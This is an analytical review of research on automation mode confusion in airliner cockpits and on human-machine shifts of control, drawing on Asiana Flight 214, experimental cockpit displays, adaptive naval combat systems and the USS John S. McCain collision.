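An airline can require pilots to call out mode changes instead of adding a device, so that when one pilot notices a change, the other learns of it too. Woods and Sarter objected that a pilot has to notice a change before announcing it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, for example, participants missed about 40 per cent of changes with the standard display, despite explicit instructions to call out every one.

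A second observer should nevertheless help. Suppose each pilot misses 35 per cent of mode changes, the middle of Boeing's range. If their misses are independent, so that one pilot's miss makes the other's no more likely, the chance that both miss a change is

0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, or about 12 per cent.

A reliable call-out rule would then cut the crew's misses by almost two thirds. The trouble is that some changes are harder to notice than others, and usually for both pilots. Suppose half of the changes are ones the pilots expect, of which each pilot misses 5 per cent, and half are unexpected, of which each misses 65 per cent. The average is still 35 per cent, but the crew does much worse:

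| Kind of change | One pilot misses | Both pilots miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 5 per cent | 0.25 per cent |
| Unexpected | 65 per cent | about 42 per cent |
| All changes | 35 per cent | about 21 per cent |

The percentages are invented, but the effect is general. The second pilot catches nearly all the expected changes that the first one misses, but expected changes are the least dangerous. The crew still misses 42 per cent of the unexpected ones, even assuming that the two pilots' misses are independent within each group of changes. If both pilots are busy with the same problem or hold the same false belief about the automation, the figure rises towards 65 per cent.

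Some evidence suggests that pilots monitor in the same way. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a full-motion simulator as they approached London Heathrow. Each pilot took a turn flying and a turn monitoring, with the autopilot on and off. Jarvis analysed a 375-second period from each flight.

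When the flying pilots flew by hand, they spent an average of 213 seconds looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is banked and whether its nose is up or down. With the autopilot on, this fell to 48 seconds. The monitoring pilots also looked at it less, with their time falling from 58 to 40 seconds. Both pilots spent more time on the navigation display instead, about 50 seconds each. Jarvis calls this "parallel monitoring" and suggests that in some accidents blamed on inadequate monitoring, both pilots may have been actively monitoring the same places.

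Jarvis measured total viewing time, so the two pilots may have looked at the same instruments at different moments. The flights also covered a busy arrival with a lot of navigation, and Jarvis did not analyze mode changes. But Jarvis's explanation would also apply to the annunciator. Pilots look where experience has taught them to expect useful information, and two pilots with similar training and experience will have learned much the same habits. Jarvis therefore considers it unrealistic to tell pilots to monitor their instruments as if they were flying by hand, and recommends research into how they could complement each other.

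If each of the three observers on Flight 214 had an independent 35 per cent chance of missing the change to HOLD, the chance of all three missing it would have been only about 4 per cent. That figure cannot be tested against one accident, especially one that investigators studied because the plane crashed. But the pilots all trusted the autothrottle, so their misses were probably not independent.

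A signal through another sense, such as vibration, may provide a more independent check than a second pilot watching the same display. If a pilot misses 35 per cent of visual changes and, say, 10 per cent of vibrations, and the misses are independent, only 3.5 per cent of mode changes would go undetected. Expectations should have less effect on whether a pilot notices a vibration, because the pilot can feel it wherever they are looking. The misses would not be completely independent, however, because a difficult approach can occupy a pilot's eyes and hands at the same time.

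## Which displays help operators understand a mode and foresee the next change?

A vibration or a brighter box might have drawn the Flight 214 crew's attention to the word HOLD, but they would still have needed to know what it meant. Since the 1990s, researchers have designed displays that describe the automation's behaviour in plainer terms or show where it will take the aircraft next. In simulators, a few of these displays helped pilots answer questions about the automation or recognise a developing problem sooner. The evidence for others consists of eye movements, workload ratings or pilots' opinions.

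### Labels for what the aircraft is doing

Most mode labels describe how the automation controls the aircraft. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, PITCH meant that the autopilot held the speed by raising or lowering the nose, and IDLE meant that the engines were at idle. Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, trace such labels to older airliners like the DC-10, whose pilots chose the targets and used the autopilot to reach them. The MD-11's flight management system also chose targets and modes, using 289 rules, but the annunciator did not show where a target had come from or what the system's objective was.

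The old annunciator showed PITCH and IDLE together during more than three kinds of behaviour, including "late descent" and "descent overspeed". In a late descent, a controller has kept the aircraft high for too long, so the system descends at close to the maximum speed to get back to the planned path as soon as possible. In a descent overspeed, the planned path is too steep, so the system holds a lower speed until the path flattens out. Only the target speed differed between the two, and a pilot who did not know the difference might be surprised when the aircraft accelerated.

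Feary and colleagues first surveyed the MD-11 pilots at Federal Express, of whom 203 (37 per cent) replied. Sixty-four per cent said the automation at least occasionally slowed the aircraft too early, and 58 per cent had at least occasionally seen unexplained altitude error messages. Only 59 per cent usually or always used the annunciator to follow the vertical guidance, while 98 per cent used the speed scale to see what speed the system was commanding. Fewer than a quarter thought their training had adequately covered how to interpret the annunciator.

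The researchers then replaced the separate labels for speed and altitude control with one of eight names for the aircraft's behaviour, including "climb", "cruise", "early descent" and "late descent". To test the new annunciator, they randomly assigned 27 MD-11 pilots to three groups of nine. The baseline group used the old annunciator with no extra training. The training group also used the old annunciator, but took a computer course on vertical guidance the night before, which lasted one and a half to two hours. The display group took the same course, illustrated with the new annunciator, and then flew with it.

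Each pilot flew from Portland to Seattle in a stationary simulator. The experimenters stopped it eight times and each time asked what the aircraft would do in a specified next situation, such as after a clearance to climb to 31,000 feet, and where its speed and altitude targets would come from. At seven of the stops, they also asked the same three questions about the current situation. The displays stayed visible throughout. Finally, the pilot moved a set of paper slides to show what the annunciator would read next.

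Some of Feary and colleagues' percentages do not match their mean scores. For example, they reported that the baseline group scored 79 per cent for the next situation, but the group's mean score was 14.67 out of 24, or 61 per cent. The percentages below come from the mean scores.

| Task | Baseline | Training only | Training and new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the current situation (21) | 74% | 80% | 92% |
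| Questions about the next situation (24) | 61% | 77% | 83% |
| All questions (45) | 67% | 79% | 87% |
| Predicting the next annunciator reading | 79% | 86% | 91% |

The display group did significantly better than the baseline group on all four measures. Of the 20-point difference in the overall question score, about 12 points came with the training and 8 with the display. This division is rough because the difference between the training and baseline groups was not statistically significant. No group used the new display without the course, so the experiment can't show whether the labels would help a pilot who had to work out their meaning alone.

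The display group's clearest advantage was in recognising the current behaviour. During the late descent, eight of its nine pilots identified this behaviour correctly, compared with four in the training group and five in the baseline group. But the answer sheet used the same names as the new annunciator, so these pilots could read the answer from the display. The slides also gave them an advantage, because they had to choose one label while the other groups had to choose two.

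Questions about the next situation are a fairer test, because no display showed the answer. On these questions, the new labels improved little on training alone. The display group correctly predicted the next behaviour 78 per cent of the time and the training group 75 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the baseline group. The two trained groups were also almost equal on the source of the next speed target. The display group was well ahead only on the source of the next altitude target, with 96 per cent against the training group's 79.

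The display group had the least experience on the MD-11, so experience does not explain its results. Its members averaged 604 hours on the aircraft, compared with 1,022 in the training group and 1,672 in the baseline group. Feary and colleagues think groups with similar experience might have shown a larger benefit, although Mauro and colleagues later found that experience made no difference to how well pilots explained the automation.

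Pilots liked the new labels, but several missed the old ones. One warned that raising or lowering the nose to control speed can cause the tail to strike the runway, so a pilot needs to know when the autopilot is doing it. A crew in Flight 214's position would have a similar objection, since they would need to know which system, if any, was controlling their speed. Feary and colleagues suggested putting this information back. They had asked their pilots to stay in the fully automatic mode as long as possible. They also wanted to test the labels in the more troublesome combinations in which the pilot has chosen some of the settings, such as the one Flight 214's crew were using.

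### Showing the path from the side

An airliner's navigation display shows the planned route from above. For a long time there was no equivalent display for climbs and descents, although these cause most of the confusion. *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (Vakil, 1996) describes a side view built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The display showed the current and next modes, the programmed path, the altitude selected on the control panel and a green line for the path the aircraft would actually follow. To predict this path, the computer extended the aircraft's present path in a straight line until it met a target or a speed limit, then calculated what the automation would do from there.

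Eight airline pilots with experience of computerised cockpits each acted as the monitoring pilot while Vakil flew. When something went wrong, they pressed a button and explained the problem. They also had to keep a drifting bar centred on the screen, which sometimes made them look away from the flight displays. Each pilot faced seven kinds of problem twice, once with the side view and once without, in different surroundings to make the repetition less obvious. A third of the flights contained no problem.

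| Problem | Difference with the side view | Statistical confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Climb too steep for the aircraft to keep its speed | Noticed 60.6 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Descent so steep that the aircraft exceeds its speed limit | Noticed 40.3 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Glideslope transmitter fails and the autopilot goes into vertical speed mode | Noticed 17.2 seconds sooner | 80% |
| Tailwind makes the autopilot abandon the planned path to hold its speed | Noticed 4.7 seconds sooner | Not significant |
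| Change to vertical speed mode near the selected altitude cancels the level-off | Noticed 46 feet closer to the altitude | Not significant |
| Flying pilot dials in the wrong altitude | Noticed after 117 feet more deviation | Not significant |
| Flaps extended too early make the aircraft climb during the approach | Noticed 0.8 seconds later | Not significant |

The two clear gains came when the aircraft was approaching a speed limit. Without the side view, a pilot would have had to work out mentally when the aircraft would reach the limit and at what altitude. Several pilots read these figures off the display and told the controller that they could not meet the altitude restriction.

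The side view made little difference when another instrument already showed the problem. In the cancelled level-off, which resembled Palmer's MD-88 incident, the green line showed the aircraft descending past its target altitude, but the pilots were watching the altitude scale. They caught the wrong altitude setting because they saw Vakil dial it in. It is harder to explain why the side view helped so little with the tailwind, since it could predict the tailwind's effect. Only one pilot seemed to use the prediction, and Vakil suggests that the others had too little experience with the vertical navigation system.

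A display can also help pilots understand a surprise even when it does not help them notice it. The flap problem was based on an Airbus A310 incident at Orly, near Paris, in 1994. The pilots reacted as soon as they saw the nose rise, with or without the side view. But they were more likely to realise with the side view that the aircraft was climbing to an altitude already set in case they had to abandon the landing. Vakil rated the pilots' explanations across all seven problems and found them better overall with the side view, at a confidence level of 90 per cent. The pilots had volunteered, so they may have been unusually interested in new cockpit technology.

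Boeing began offering a side view as an option on the 737 in 2003, and it later became an option on the 777, the 787 and the Airbus A350. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues trace this history in *Increasing Pilot’s Understanding of Future Automation State*, a NASA Langley study from about 2019. They point out that the side view on these aircraft shows the planned path and the current direction of flight, but not upcoming mode changes. NASA's version adds a green line that predicts the path for the next five minutes, accounting for wind and speed changes, and green circles that mark where the mode will change and name the new mode.

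Etherington and colleagues based their test on a common instruction from air traffic control. An aircraft starting its descent towards New York must cross a point on the route at 11,000 feet and 250 knots, and the controller tells the crew to slow to 250 knots early. A jet can't easily slow down and descend at the same time, so it descends gently at first and ends up above its planned path. A line extending its present direction makes it look as if the aircraft will cross the point too high. But once the aircraft has slowed, it descends faster than planned and meets the restriction without any help.

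Ten airline crews tested a new display that included a prediction, in a full-motion simulator with displays like those of the 787. All the pilots extended the speed brakes to get back to the planned path when they flew without the prediction, but could see that this was unnecessary when they had it. On average, they rated the new display above 6 out of 7 for acceptability and above 80 out of 100 for usability, and reported no extra workload.

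This is evidence that the prediction can prevent an unnecessary intervention. Pilots who mistrust the automation may take over when it is working properly. But Etherington and colleagues write that many pilots "quickly forgot about the system" and went back to the speed brakes when they became busier. They expected training and daily use to solve this. Their results for the display were mainly ratings and comments, and they did not report how many mode changes the pilots missed.

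In *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2020) compared two further displays with a 787-like cockpit. "Automation Does What?" was meant to make pilots more aware of the aircraft's path, and the "Automation Function Configuration Display" showed how the automation was set up. The comparison relied on guided discussion and pilots' comments, which can help identify a confusing symbol or missing information but can't establish whether pilots would make fewer mode errors with either display.

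### Redesigning the controls and the modes

Even with a display of the coming path, the pilot still chooses modes with buttons that don't show what will happen. In the mid-1990s, Hutchins proposed in *The Integrated Mode Management Interface* that a graphical screen replace the mode control panel of a Boeing airliner. The pilot would choose a mode by touching a symbol for what the aircraft should do.

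Hutchins watched a captain press the button that makes the autopilot follow the programmed route. The next point on the route was off to one side and almost level with the aircraft, so the aircraft turned sharply. The captain took over the steering and pressed the button again, and the aircraft made another unexpected turn. The button's effect depended on which point came next and where the aircraft was. On Hutchins's screen, the pilot would have to find that point on the map and touch it, and would then see that it was beside the aircraft. Finding the point takes longer than pressing a button, but Hutchins argued that a pilot should check its position anyway.

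The vertical half of the screen addressed conflicts between the pilot's settings and the programmed route. Hutchins observed five Boeing 757 departures from San Diego on a route with an altitude limit of 8,000 feet. Three of the crews were surprised when the aircraft levelled off at that altitude. In one case, the controller had cleared the crew to climb straight to 14,000 feet, and they had set 14,000 on the panel and engaged vertical navigation. The aircraft levelled off because the limit was still in the computer. Hutchins wanted a single picture to show pilots all the instructions that affected the path and which one would take effect.

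These incidents are good evidence of the problem, but they do not show that the new screen would solve it. Hutchins installed a working version in a NASA simulator and built the evaluation flights around the same incidents. Success on those flights would show that the screen dealt with the confusion it was designed for, but it would be weaker evidence about new errors, such as touching the wrong symbol.

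At Boeing, Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw redesigned the modes themselves. According to Rosenkrans, a typical airliner had about 25 modes, while the redesigned system would have had seven, which also covered approaches, landings and taxiing. The labels described the flight path, with words such as CLIMB and LEFT TURN. The display would show whether the aircraft was following the programmed route or the pilot's own settings, and a "preview line" would accompany any new target the pilot entered on the panel. This information could have helped the crews at San Diego, who had not realised that the route's altitude limit still applied.

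Mumaw (2021) writes in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* that a handful of redesigns removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. This supports the general approach, but Mumaw is one of the designers and does not separate the effects of fewer modes, clearer labels and the preview. Reducing 25 modes to seven also does not necessarily remove the rules behind them. If one CLIMB mode controls speed differently in different circumstances, some of the complexity remains but the label no longer shows it.

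Other designers tried pictures instead of words. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics It Ought to Be in Pictures* (2000) shows a mode annunciator that represents a descent with a nose-down aircraft symbol and includes the level-off altitude in the same drawing. The drawing shows the current and next modes together, but this design example is not evidence that pilots understand such a display better.

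### Moving the mode information

An easier approach is to keep the modes as they are and show them somewhere more useful. Li, Horn and colleagues drew green borders around the speed, altitude or heading, which made people less likely to miss a mode change. The borders may also help with understanding, because they show which values the automation is controlling. If Flight 214 had had this display, the border around the airspeed would probably have disappeared when the autothrottle went into HOLD, since the autopilot was already off. The crew would not have needed to know what HOLD meant, but they would have had to notice that the border was gone.

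The borders do not show the next mode or how the automation is controlling a value. For example, the speed would have the same border whether the autopilot was adjusting pitch or the autothrottle was adjusting thrust.

In *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes*, Li, White and colleagues (2016) moved the mode labels from the main display to the mode control panel. Pilots often treat the buttons on the panel as a sign of the active mode, and instructors tell them to look down at the annunciator after every selection. Labels beside the buttons would let pilots see the requested mode and the active mode in the same place. In a Boeing 747 simulator, 19 professional pilots, private pilots and aerospace engineers had shorter average fixations and smaller pupils when the labels were on the panel. Li and colleagues interpret the smaller pupils as a sign of lower workload.

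These measures do not show that anyone noticed more mode changes or understood them better. A short fixation may mean that a person read the label easily or that they thought about it only briefly. The new position should help most when a pilot has just pressed a button. It may help less with an uncommanded change, when the pilot has no reason to look at the panel. The green borders are better suited to uncommanded changes because pilots look at the speed and altitude throughout the flight.

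The table compares five of the designs.

| Design | People tested | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour labels with training (Feary and colleagues) | 27 MD-11 pilots in three groups | Correct answers about current and next behaviour | 87%, against 79% with training alone and 67% with neither |
| Side view of the path (Vakil) | 8 airline pilots | Time or altitude deviation before noticing a problem | Clearly better for 2 of 7 problems |
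| Five-minute path prediction (Etherington and colleagues) | 20 airline pilots in 10 crews | Ratings and use of speed brakes | High ratings; could prevent unnecessary braking |
| Green borders (Li, Horn and colleagues) | 20 people, novices to experienced pilots | Mode changes called out | About 20% missed instead of 40% |
| Labels beside the mode controls (Li, White and colleagues) | 19 pilots and engineers | Eye movements and pupil size | Shorter fixations and smaller pupils |

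Only the green-border experiment counted how often pilots missed mode changes. Vakil's test provides the best evidence that a display can help pilots foresee trouble, because his pilots had to notice each problem without being asked about it, whereas Feary and colleagues' pilots knew at every stop that a question was coming. None of the five tests covered months of ordinary flying, in which pilots might come to rely on a new display or forget to use it, as some of NASA's pilots did.

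### Why airliners have changed little

By 2021, according to Mumaw, the interfaces on the newest airliners had changed little, and mode confusion was still contributing to accidents and incidents. He attributes the lack of change to economic factors, including shared pilot ratings, certification risk and the cost of training.

A type rating qualifies a pilot to fly a particular type of aircraft. If a new version shares a rating with an older one, an airline can use the same pilots on both and needs to teach them only the differences. A manufacturer that replaced 25 familiar modes with seven new ones could lose the shared rating as a selling point. Even if regulators allowed a shared rating, pilots who alternated between the versions might carry expectations from one to the other, as the Flight 214 trainee did from the A320 to the 777.

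Certification creates a similar incentive, because regulators have already accepted a manufacturer's existing annunciator, while a new one might need more tests or late changes. In 2006 the United States amended the relevant standard for the first time since 1964, requiring that the functions, controls, indications and alerts of flight guidance systems be designed to "minimize flight crew errors and confusion" (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). But the official guidance, which Rosenkrans quotes, suggested marking a newly engaged mode with a feature such as a box or flashing for about ten seconds. Boeing's displays already had such a box, and pilots still missed many of the changes it marked. A manufacturer could therefore follow this part of the guidance without changing the labels or the logic.

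Airlines could also avoid the problem without buying a new interface. Hutchins reports that in the 1990s United Airlines did not teach vertical navigation in its training centre and expected pilots to learn it in service. Southwest put metal covers over the vertical and lateral navigation buttons on its 737s so that crews could not use them. This removes one source of confusion, but the airline loses functions it has paid for.

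Mumaw's explanation is convincing, but the evidence for the redesigns may also have been too weak to justify these costs. A manufacturer would certainly have to pay for certification and training, while the evidence came from experiments with a few dozen pilots at most, many of which measured something other than errors. The benefit in service is also hard to predict, because pilots usually recover from mode confusion before it causes harm.

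Mumaw's "Plan B" is an extra display, which he calls an interpreter, that airlines could fit to existing aircraft. It would use simple graphics to show what the autopilot is doing and what it will do next, without changing the autopilot or its controls. Because pilots could keep using the familiar annunciator, an interpreter should be less of a threat to a shared type rating than a new set of modes. It would still need approval and some training, and it would compete with everything else in the cockpit for the pilot's attention. Its software would also have to either reproduce the autopilot's behaviour exactly, including rare exceptions like HOLD, or read that behaviour directly from the aircraft's computers.

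Reitsma (2025), in *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, tested displays that translate system faults and hazards into their effects on where the aircraft can fly. These displays do not explain autopilot modes, but they interpret information in a similar way, so the results suggest how pilots might use a mode display. For example, official warnings of dangerous weather give the area as a list of coordinates, which pilots often misread, while the new displays drew the area on a map. With the new displays, 32 airline pilots made better-informed decisions in four scenarios, though not necessarily faster ones.

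Some of Reitsma's pilots also relied too much on the colours and avoided an airport or area without fully understanding what was wrong with it. Pilots with an interpreter display might likewise trust it and stop checking the annunciator, which would be safe only while the display was correct.

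## Does it matter whether the operator or the machine starts the change of control?

A driver who presses "set" on a cruise control expects the car to take over control of its speed, whereas the crew of Flight 214 did not notice when the autothrottle stopped controlling the plane's speed. This suggests that operators should start changes of control themselves. But operators need the most help when they are overloaded, which is when they have the least time to ask for it.

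Researchers call automation adaptable if the human changes how much the machine does, and adaptive if the machine makes that change. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) adds that an adaptive system needs criteria for shifting work, such as the operator's workload or performance. In one of Inagaki's examples, a change of wind forces pilots to use a runway that has no equipment for automatic landings, so they disconnect the autopilot. The system is not adaptive, because nobody designed this shift of control to improve safety or reduce workload, and it makes the flight less safe and the workload heavier.

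De Greef and Arciszewski write in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that an overloaded operator would very likely neglect the extra task of switching levels of automation. They think it would be more feasible for a supervisor to make the change, though the supervisor would probably need an independent measure of the operator's workload. Adaptive automation avoids this problem because the machine starts the change, but the operator may miss the shift, as with other uncommanded transitions. It also conflicts with the common cockpit design principle that the human should always have final authority over the machine.

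### When there is no time to ask

Machine-started shifts are easiest to justify in emergencies that last a few seconds. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a driver who has not reacted to sudden braking by the vehicle ahead. The car's computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Both designs require it to recognise the danger and to recognise that the driver is not braking. If these two judgements fail independently, the chances of avoiding an accident are:

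*Automatic braking: P(computer recognises danger) × P(computer recognises driver's inaction)*

*Warning: P(computer recognises danger) × P(computer recognises driver's inaction) × P(driver responds to warning)*

If the three probabilities are 95, 99 and 80 per cent, automatic braking prevents 94 per cent of accidents and a warning prevents 75 per cent. These figures are invented, but automatic braking can never do worse than a warning in this model, because a warning adds a step that can fail.

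Both designs also produce the same number of false alarms. A needless warning may make the driver distrust the system, but needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. False alarms could easily outnumber real emergencies. For example, there might be 100,000 occasions on which a driver is not braking, only ten of them dangerous. If the computer wrongly detects danger on one in every thousand safe occasions, and the other figures are unchanged, it would brake correctly about nine times and needlessly about 99 times.

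The computer could reduce its errors by waiting for more information. The delay has little effect on automatic braking, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. The case for letting the machine act is therefore stronger when time is short, provided its sensors are good enough.

Inagaki and Sheridan's model counts accidents avoided but leaves out what the driver believes about who is in control. This hardly matters for emergency braking, which a driver can feel and is over in seconds. The 777's change to HOLD was silent and lasted until just before impact, so the argument for automatic braking does not apply to changes like it.

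The machine can also intervene without taking over completely. Inagaki and Sheridan describe a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. With "hard protection", the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. With "soft protection", the steering wheel stiffens, but the driver can still turn it with more force. A driver with a good reason to swerve could do so, and the stiff wheel would also signal that the machine had intervened.

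In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after its crew responded to a ground proximity warning by applying full thrust to climb but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended to descend. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. Such a mechanism would take little authority from the pilots, because it would act on their most recent intention.

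### Different levels for different radar tracks

Naval officers often have more time than a driver in an emergency, but they may have dozens of ships and aircraft to watch. The ship's combat management system represents each one as a "track". The crew has to work out what type of craft it is, whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, and whether to act against it.

De Greef, Arciszewski and their colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO designed a system in which the human and the machine both do this work for every track. The system stores their conclusions separately, so it can compare them at any time. The level of automation determines how it uses the machine's conclusions:

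| Level | What the machine does | What happens if the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | Shows its conclusion when the operator asks | The machine takes no action |
| CONSENT | Points out where its conclusion differs from the operator's | The machine takes no action |
| VETO | Acts on its conclusion and alerts the operator | The machine's action goes ahead |
| SYSTEM | Takes over the task entirely | The machine's action goes ahead |

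The system adjusts the operator's workload by changing how many tracks the machine handles for each task. For instance, it could identify routine airliners by itself while an officer identifies an unknown aircraft.

Either a specific danger or general overload can start a shift. If the operator has missed or put off dealing with a danger, such as a hostile missile that nobody has engaged by the time it reaches a certain distance, the machine takes over that one task, even if the operator is not overloaded. If the operator is overloaded, the machine takes over the work that matters least to the operator's understanding of the situation and gives it back when the workload drops.

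Overload is difficult to detect. De Greef and Arciszewski note that bodily signs of stress appear late and may only show that someone is working harder to keep performing well. Laboratory studies often measure performance on an artificial second task, which would be impractical on a real ship. De Greef and Arciszewski instead monitored how often the operator's conclusions differed from the machine's and how quickly the operator reacted when the system flagged a difference. Neither measure was reliable alone, because there were few such events and reaction times varied widely.

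They combined these measures with an estimate of how demanding the situation was, based on the number of tracks and how many were unknown, suspect or hostile. To check the estimate, they had 18 students handle scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload significantly higher at each step. This supports the estimate, though the scenarios differed so much that almost any sensible measure would have detected the differences.

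Four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy then tested the adaptive system against a non-adaptive version. They worked through demanding scenarios of about 20 minutes, some involving conventional warfare and others smuggling and a possible terrorist attack. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010) reports an efficiency gain of 60 per cent overall and 65 per cent in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios, with no negative side effects. De Greef and Arciszewski add that the officers' ratings of workload and trust did not differ between the two versions.

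This is good evidence that the adaptive system helped these eight people under heavy load. But the officers never got to change the level themselves, so the study does not show that the machine was better at choosing when to shift. Some of the gain may have come from the machine doing more of the work. The equal workload ratings are surprising for a system meant to relieve overload, although the officers may have used the time they saved to deal with other tracks.

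De Greef and Arciszewski do not list any measure of whether the officers knew which tracks the machine was handling. This would be useful to know, because setting levels separately creates many more modes to follow. With 34 tracks, an officer would have to know the level of each one, possibly for several tasks, instead of one setting for the whole system.

Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, propose limiting this uncertainty with "working agreements", in which the operator sets the lowest and highest permitted levels of automation in advance. The machine can still start a shift when the operator is busy, but only within limits the operator chose when there was time to think. The operator would still need a signal showing the machine's current level.

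*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which the human starts the shifts. Six professional drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections by up to 15 drones. The pilots saw a miniature three-dimensional model of the site through a headset. They could fly one drone by hand or edit its route while the others carried on automatically. When a pilot took manual control, the drone's marker turned yellow on the model and on a separate map, and two text panels showed "Manual".

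An early version also zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it. This let pilots take control more quickly, but they said they lost track of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues made the zoom gentler. A display can therefore clarify one drone's mode while making the rest of the fleet harder to follow. The pilots could supervise five to ten drones while staying aware of the situation. With more, they tended to wait for alerts and react to them. The study did not include machine-started changes, so it can't be used to compare the two approaches. It does suggest that operators who must start each shift themselves can keep up with only a limited number of machines.

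### The collision of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) trace it to a change of control that began as an attempt to help an overloaded sailor.

At 5:19 that morning, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the ship's course while also adjusting the throttles. He ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles at the lee helm, a station next to the helmsman's. De Greef and Arciszewski considered it more feasible for someone else to notice the overload and move some of the work, as the captain did here, but he moved it to another person rather than to a machine.

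The captain had ordered only throttle control moved to the lee helm. During the transfer, a sailor unintentionally moved steering control there as well, according to the safety board's findings, which the boating magazine PassageMaker reprints. Soule, who summarises the board's analysis on a blog, writes that it is unclear which sailor did so. The helmsman had been holding the rudders one to four degrees to the right to counteract a current. When steering control moved to the lee helm, the rudders moved to the centre and the ship began to turn left.

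| Time | Event | Rate of turn to the left |
|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | Lee helm takes control of steering | |
| 5:20:47 | Lee helm takes control of the left propeller shaft | |
| 5:21 | Helmsman reports a loss of steering | 0.26 degrees per second |
| 5:22:04 | Lee helm takes control of the right shaft | About 0.25 |
| 5:22:07 | Left shaft slows; right shaft does not | |
| 5:22:40 | Right shaft still at its earlier speed | About 0.41 |
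| 5:23:01 | Emergency station at the stern takes control of steering | |
| 5:23:16 | Helm takes control of steering | |
| 5:23:24 | Lee helm matches the two shafts | About 0.54 |
| 5:23:27 | Stern station takes control of steering again | |
| 5:23:44 | Ship is almost on a steady course | About 0.04 |
| 5:23:58 | Collision | |

The steering was available throughout, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, but the helmsman believed it had failed. No supervisor had ordered steering control moved, so none of them knew that it had been. The Diplomat (2017) adds that nobody thought to check whether the helmsman could take control back at the wheel. Instead, the crew switched to the backup steering units and sent sailors to the emergency station at the stern, which would have been sensible if the steering had really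 failed.

The throttle transfer caused a second misunderstanding. The lee helmsman took control of the two propeller shafts separately and did not link them. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, only the left shaft slowed, and the right one kept pushing the ship to the left for more than a minute. The second-in-command noticed that the ship was slowing less than expected, but nobody on the bridge realised that the shafts were running at different speeds.

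Each transfer of steering could also move the rudders, because they went to whatever angle was set at the station taking control. The control at the stern was set to 33 degrees left, and the sailor there took over without checking it, which made the turn worse. The Navy counts five transfers of steering, though its timeline gives times for only four. Flight 214's crew had a similar problem with the 3,000-foot altitude the trainee had set earlier, which had no effect until he changed modes.

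There is less evidence about what the sailors saw on their screens. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* describes how journalists recreated the touch-screen displays with help from a former Navy technician and a sailor who had stood watch on the McCain. They identified a button that had to be on for the two shafts to work together, but many of the settings that morning remain unknown. Naval Technology reports that the safety board concluded the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely, and that conclusion is better evidence against the design than any single reconstructed screen.

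The steering mode also mattered. At 4:36 the captain had ordered a change from automatic steering to "backup manual". The NTSB found that this mode allowed an "unintentional, unilateral transfer of steering control", so one station could take the steering without the other's agreement. Another mode would have guarded against this. The mode change was deliberate, but its most important side effect went unnoticed for 44 minutes.

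The NTSB identified the probable cause as poor Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Soule notes that sailors could qualify for these stations without demonstrating a transfer of control. Several of those on watch were on loan from another ship, USS Antietam, whose steering controls differed significantly. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* also criticises the decision to move the throttles in a congested waterway.

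Therefore, only the people who know about an operator-started shift expect it. The captain expected the throttles to move, but the helmsman had no warning that he would lose the steering. For the helmsman, a transfer by the sailor beside him differed little in practice from one by a machine.

### Requiring an acknowledgment

An accidental transfer would have been less likely if the lee helmsman had needed to confirm that he was taking the steering, or the helmsman that he was giving it up. In 2013 Eric Geiselman and three colleagues proposed a similar safeguard for autopilots. According to AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign*, they objected that the required warning comes only after an autopilot has disengaged. Geiselman compared a sudden disconnection to a pilot throwing up their hands and telling the co-pilot, "Your plane!" The researchers wanted the warning to come first,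 and the autopilot to disengage only after the pilot had acknowledged having control.

The proposal is based on two 2009 crashes, a Colgan Air flight at Buffalo and an Air France flight off Brazil, rather than on an experiment that measured how pilots used the new procedure. The crashes are reasonable grounds for testing the procedure, but we can't tell from them how quickly pilots would respond or what new errors they would make.

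The main practical problem is that an autopilot may disconnect because it can no longer fly the aircraft safely. A designer has to decide what happens if the pilot does not acknowledge the handover. If the autopilot disconnects anyway after a few seconds, the request for acknowledgment is only an advance warning. If it stays engaged, it may make the situation worse. The proposal is more promising when the machine can detect that it is approaching a limit, as in Norman's example of an autopilot that gradually compensates for ice on one wing. The autopilot could prompt the pilot to take over while it still had some control left.

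An acknowledgment also proves only that someone pressed a button. If pilots had to confirm every mode change, they would probably start doing so out of habit, much as people stop responding to frequent alarms. It would be better to require confirmation only when control of something important passes between pilot and machine. On Flight 214, for example, the aircraft could have required the trainee to confirm that he was now controlling the speed. That would have contradicted his false belief more directly than a brighter HOLD label, though he was busy and might have confirmed it without thinking.

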